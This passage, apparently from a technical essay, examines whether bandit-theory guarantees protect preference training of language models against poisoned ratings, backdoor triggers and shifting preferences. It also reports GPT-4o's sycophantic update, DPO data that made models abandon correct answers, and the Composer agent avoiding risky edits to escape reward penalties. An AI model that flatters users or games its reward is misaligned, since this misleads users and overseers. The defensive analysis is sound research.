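*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that standard methods such as DPO assume fixed preferences, and proposes a version that gives older comparisons less weight. This gives an attacker's labels more influence at first, but that influence fades. Suppose labels arrive at a constant rate and lose 1% of their weight each day. After a year, the latest day's labels have about 1% of the total weight, compared with 0.27% without discounting, so an attacker who controls that day's labelling has almost four times as much influence. The influence of those labels falls to a tenth of its initial level after about 230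 days.

Bandit researchers have a separate theory of changing rewards. Ordinary regret compares the learner with one arm throughout, whereas dynamic regret compares it with the best arm in each round:

dynamic regret = Σₜ [ maxᵢ μ(i, t) − μ(a(t), t) ],

where μ(i, t) is arm i's mean reward in round t. In the earlier example, two arms with a gap of 0.1 swap places after 10,000 rounds, and Tsallis-INF takes until round 20,000 to give them equal probability. Its ordinary regret at that point is about zero, because the two arms have equal totals. Its dynamic regret is about 900 or more, since it mostly played the wrong arm for 10,000 rounds.

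AdSwitch, by Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, was the first algorithm with a nearly optimal bound on dynamic regret that doesn't need to know the number of changes. Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information*, explain how it works:

1. After rejecting an arm, the learner starts rechecks of it at random times.
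2. Constants aside, confirming a change of size ε takes about 1/ε² plays, so 100 plays for a change of 0.1 and 10,000 for a change of 0.01.
3. Small changes take more plays to confirm but also cause less regret, so the learner can look for them less often. It can ignore changes smaller than the arm's gap, because they can't make that arm the best.
4. If a recheck shows a change, the learner discards its estimates and starts again.

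Many changes don't justify a restart. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) call an arm unsafe once its total shortfall over some interval of n rounds reaches √(Kn). They count a significant shift only when every arm has become unsafe. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the worse arm becomes unsafe after 200 rounds. If headline B overtakes A by ten percentage points for 150 rounds and then falls back, A stays safe and no significant shift occurs. Their algorithm, META, replays discarded arms at random times and compares the arms' totals over the same rounds.

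*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) gives a general method, MASTER, for adapting an algorithm designed for fixed rewards to changing rewards. It schedules copies of the algorithm for periods of different lengths, and in each round the scheduled copy with the shortest period makes the choice. Short runs reveal large changes quickly, and long runs can reveal small ones.

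In the table, S is the number of periods between changes and V is the total change in the mean rewards. The bounds omit constants and logarithms, and MASTER's bound also omits K.

| Algorithm | Reason for a restart | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| AdSwitch | An arm's mean reward has changed | √(KST) |
| META | Every arm looks unsafe | √(KST), where S counts only periods between significant shifts |
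| MASTER | Rewards are well above or below what its optimistic estimates allow | The smaller of √(ST) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T |

The factors omitted from these regret bounds are very large. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests cannot detect anything in runs of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. With two arms and the settings Wei and Luo proposed, the minimum is 143 billion. MASTER's regret bound for a million rounds is at least 1.4 billion, and it falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. META's bound is no more useful for a million rounds, because it includes a factor of log³ T, which is about 2,600 at that scale. In simulations by Gerogiannis and colleagues, methods that used standard statistical tests for a change consistently outperformed MASTER.

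### Why a detected change doesn't reveal malice

As with the two headlines, a real change in readers' tastes and a run of bought clicks can produce identical data, so a change-tracking algorithm must respond to both in the same way. But the learner should rely on the new data rather than the old after a real change, and do the reverse after an attack. An algorithm that restarts whenever it detects a change may therefore discard its uncorrupted data just when an attack begins.

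Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe the same problem for classifiers that learn from a stream of data. They argue that existing detectors cannot distinguish real changes from ones an attacker has faked. A fake change can make the classifier adapt needlessly or adapt late to a real change. Their detector, a small neural network that learns what the stream normally looks like, resisted poisoning well in their experiments. Such a method can help when poisoned examples look unusual, but not when an attacker's ratings look like those of ordinary users.

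Suk and Kpotufe's guarantee also assumes an oblivious adversary, one that doesn't react to the learner's choices. They cite a 2021 result by Marinov and Zimmert that no algorithm can achieve the best rate without knowing the number of switches if the timing of the switches may depend on those choices. An attacker who watches a chatbot's updates can time the switches in response to them.

### Sincere feedback that misled training

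Harmful feedback can also be steady. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The changes in the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

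The update looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve an attack or false ratings. If users reliably approve of agreeable answers, their ratings can be honest and statistically stable, so a test like SAO's would not flag them. A learner with low regret on those ratings would become sycophantic, because agreeable answers are the best arm under the reported rewards.

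Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy can also arise without any human ratings. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model had answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways and measured how often a model gave up its correct answer. In half of OLMo 3's training comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written the rejected one.

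| Comparisons used for DPO | Correct answers the model gave up |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12% |
| Full dataset | 32% |
| Only the pairs written by the two Qwen models | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The larger Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO increases the probability of whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, which can include tendencies not visible in any single answer. Only 11 of the 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded false agreement. Removing up to 60,000 comparisons with a filtering method that worked for other behaviours had only a weak effect.

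The larger model may well have written the better answer in nearly every pair. In that case the labels are correct, the corruption budget C is close to zero, and there is no change to detect. The bandit guarantees would all apply, but the model would still become more sycophantic.

Detectors can still be useful. A developer can treat an alarm as a reason to investigate instead of an automatic signal to switch algorithms, so that a false alarm wastes only some staff time. It also helps to monitor something other than the reward. At one stage, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

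### What low regret allows

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000,000 prompts, and 100 of them contain a backdoor trigger. The model gives the best possible answer to every ordinary prompt and fails completely on every triggered one. Each failure adds at most 1 to the regret, so the total is at most 100, even compared with a perfect model. A learner can therefore have regret well below √T, which is 1,000 here, without ever handling the trigger safely. Logarithmic bounds don't rule this out either, since the bounds for UCB1 and Tsallis-INF are above 200 over a million rounds even with a large gap of 0.5.

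Giving failures a larger penalty doesn't help. If each failure counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the 100 failures add up to 100,000, but a regret bound of 1,000 also grows to 1,000,000 because regret bounds are proportional to the range of the rewards.

More data could help in principle. If the trigger appears at a constant rate of one prompt in 10,000, a learner that fails on every triggered prompt will have T/10,000 failures after T prompts, which exceeds √T once T passes 100 million. A learner with regret below √T would then have to handle some triggered prompts safely. But this requires honest feedback on triggered prompts during training, and an attacker who knows the trigger can limit its use or save it until training is over.

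A developer who knew the trigger could use a separate learner for prompts that contain it. But with two options and 100 rounds, Tsallis-INF's worst-case regret bound would still be about 58, more than half the maximum loss.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) trace the problem to an assumption in most of learning theory that no single mistake does too much harm. They multiply rewards instead of adding them. Each round's reward is the probability of avoiding irreparable harm in that round, so the product is the probability of avoiding it throughout. If a learner takes a 1% risk in each of 100 rounds and no risk in any others, its rewards add up to only 1 less than the maximum, but its chance of avoiding harm throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

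Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in the worst case, any algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's choices follow a learnable pattern and advice for one situation is also fairly safe in similar ones, their algorithm's total regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the time horizon T grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to problems in which actions have lasting effects. The learner follows an ordinary algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

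These results depend on an honest mentor. For a chatbot, that would mean relying on a small group of trusted people for the answers that matter most, instead of on everyone who submits ratings.

### Few options and a clear winner

A language model can write far more answers than any developer could test. The bound √(KT) is higher than T whenever the number of arms K is larger than the number of rounds T, so treating every answer as an arm gives no guarantee. Algorithms that describe answers by a list of d features, such as RCDB, replace K with d in their bounds. But they assume the features capture everything that matters to raters, and a developer is unlikely to include a feature for an unknown trigger.

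The premise holds much better when a company chooses between whole models. Testing five candidate versions on users, for example, is a bandit problem with five arms. The rewards must still measure the right thing, which they didn't do in OpenAI's user test of the sycophantic update.

Clear winners are also less common than the theory of benign feedback suggests. If raters prefer one answer to another 51% of the time, the gap is 0.01. For two options and a million comparisons, the logarithmic bound for Saha and Gaillard's dueling algorithm is then about 6,900. Its worst-case bound is lower, at about 5,700, so the guarantee for benign feedback adds nothing here.

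When preferences also change, a learner may not be able to tell from comparisons which option is safe. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved a dynamic regret bound of order √(SKT) for an algorithm that needs to know the number of changes. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, found that a learner without that knowledge cannot achieve a regret bound that counts only significant shifts if the only assumption is that every round has a Condorcet winner.

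The proof uses three options. In half the rounds, chosen at random, A always beats C, while B narrowly loses to A and narrowly beats C. In the other half, all the preferences are reversed. B is safe because it is never far behind the current winner. But every comparison between two different options comes out 50–50 on average, so the learner cannot discover that B is the safe one. For some assignment of the three roles, the learner's dynamic regret over T rounds is at least T/8, or 125,000 over a million rounds.

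Two equally large groups of raters with opposite tastes would produce the same data. In this case the developer can record which group each rater belongs to, a remedy the theorem doesn't cover. The comparisons within each group then show a clear order.

The example also conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model, under which if A beats C by a wide margin, then A must clearly beat B or B must clearly beat C. Suk and Agarwal give an algorithm for preferences with this kind of consistency. Its dynamic regret is of order √(KST), up to logarithms, where S counts only the periods between significant shifts. The algorithm doesn't need S as an input.

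### How much corruption the bounds allow

Tsallis-INF's corruption bound improves on its worst-case bound only if an adversary controls less than 0.4% of the rounds. RCDB allows about 0.1% false labels when the developer doesn't know their number. A modest bias that all users share would exceed both limits. For example, if users approve of agreeable answers five percentage points more often than they would on reflection, that adds up to 50,000 extra approvals over a million ratings, or 5%.

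A narrow attack corrupts much less feedback. Hillel and colleagues describe a common belief that combining many users' ratings dilutes any one user's influence, which is reasonable for a model's average behaviour. With 250 false labels in a million, C is at most 250, so the bounds apply and regret stays low. But a backdoor that affects only a few prompts can do its damage while regret stays within such a bound, as in the example with 100 triggered prompts. So for narrow backdoors, the assumption about corruption often holds, but the guarantee doesn't prevent the harm.

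The bounds are most informative when an attacker wants to change behaviour that raters judge often and controls only a small share of the labels. A company with paid raters, a few of whom are dishonest, could be in this situation. However, checking that the share is small enough would be expensive. Suppose two honest raters disagree on 25% of comparisons. If 0.4% of the labels are flipped, a second honest rater will disagree with 25.2% of all the labels. Even if the developer knew the 25% rate exactly, detecting the increase with reasonable confidence would take about 190,000 second opinions.

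### Design ideas that survive without the theorems

Several mechanisms from the bandit algorithms can still be useful in a training pipeline, although their regret bounds no longer apply. One is to recheck settled questions at random. A developer could send a random sample of old comparisons to new raters and keep the selection secret. Based on AdSwitch's calculation, it would take roughly 100 rechecks to find a shift of ten percentage points and about 10,000 to find a shift of one point. The developer would have to sample each topic separately, because an overall average could hide an attack on a single topic, such as medical questions.

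Auer and colleagues proved that random rechecks work in bandit problems, and Gerogiannis and colleagues tested change detection on simulated bandits. Neither group used preference data. Rechecks would miss any bias the new raters share with the old ones.

A developer could adapt Lykouris and colleagues' subsampled layers to preference training by dividing the user accounts into ten groups, training a separate reward model on each group's ratings, and using the median score. An attacker with a single account could then influence only one of the ten models. If 250 poisoned ratings came from many accounts, each reward model would be trained on about 25 of them. Splitting the data this way should help if an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples, but not if it needs a certain share of the data.

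Lykouris and colleagues proved their result for bandits and did not test it on language models, where an experiment by Blank and colleagues points to a likely weakness. Training on the comparisons that seemed most likely to cause sycophancy made a model hardly more sycophantic than training on a random subset of the same data. The cause is spread so widely through the data that separate learners would probably all become sycophantic, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

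Limits on the influence of any one source have more direct support. The attack in Hillel and colleagues' main experiments used 200 poisoned ratings. With a limit of ten ratings per account, which they did not test, the attacker would need 20 accounts.

Blank and colleagues compared data from two Qwen models with data from many models. For half of OLMo 3's comparisons, GPT-4.1 selected the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on that half alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase in sycophancy. They found a similar pattern in Tülu 3, another open model. DPO on its original comparisons, which came from a pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy, while DPO on answers from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. These tests don't isolate the effect of having more sources, because a judge also selected the answers in the pooled data.

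A developer could apply the same principle to reward signals by limiting how much weight a new signal takes from the existing ones. OpenAI's ratings did harm partly because the new signals weakened an older one.

A trusted reference set is a collection of prompts that reliable people have checked and that is kept out of the training data. The developer tests each new model on it before release. Cursor similarly runs every new version of Composer through a set of evaluations first. Such tests are powerful when they cover the right behaviour. With Blank and colleagues' 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a rate of 12% by about one percentage point, so a rise to 32% would be unmistakable. OpenAI had many evaluations but none for sycophancy, and it has since begun adding sycophancy evaluations.

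Random prompts are a poor way to find rare triggers. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a reference set of 10,000 random prompts has about a 37% chance of missing it.

Finally, a fallback should be reversible. SAO never switches back, so even a short attack can reduce its performance for the rest of the run. Bubeck and Slivkins suggested studying rewards that are adversarial for a few short periods and random otherwise. A developer can keep earlier versions of a model, go back to one when something looks wrong, and resume updates after finding the cause.

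OpenAI tested this when it withdrew the sycophantic update. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was completed. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Restoring an old model leaves the ratings that caused the problem in the data, so the next update may bring the problem back unless the developer also traces and removes them. The developer also has to know there is a problem before deciding to restore an old model. Sycophancy was visible to ordinary users within days, but a backdoor can remain unnoticed until someone uses its trigger.
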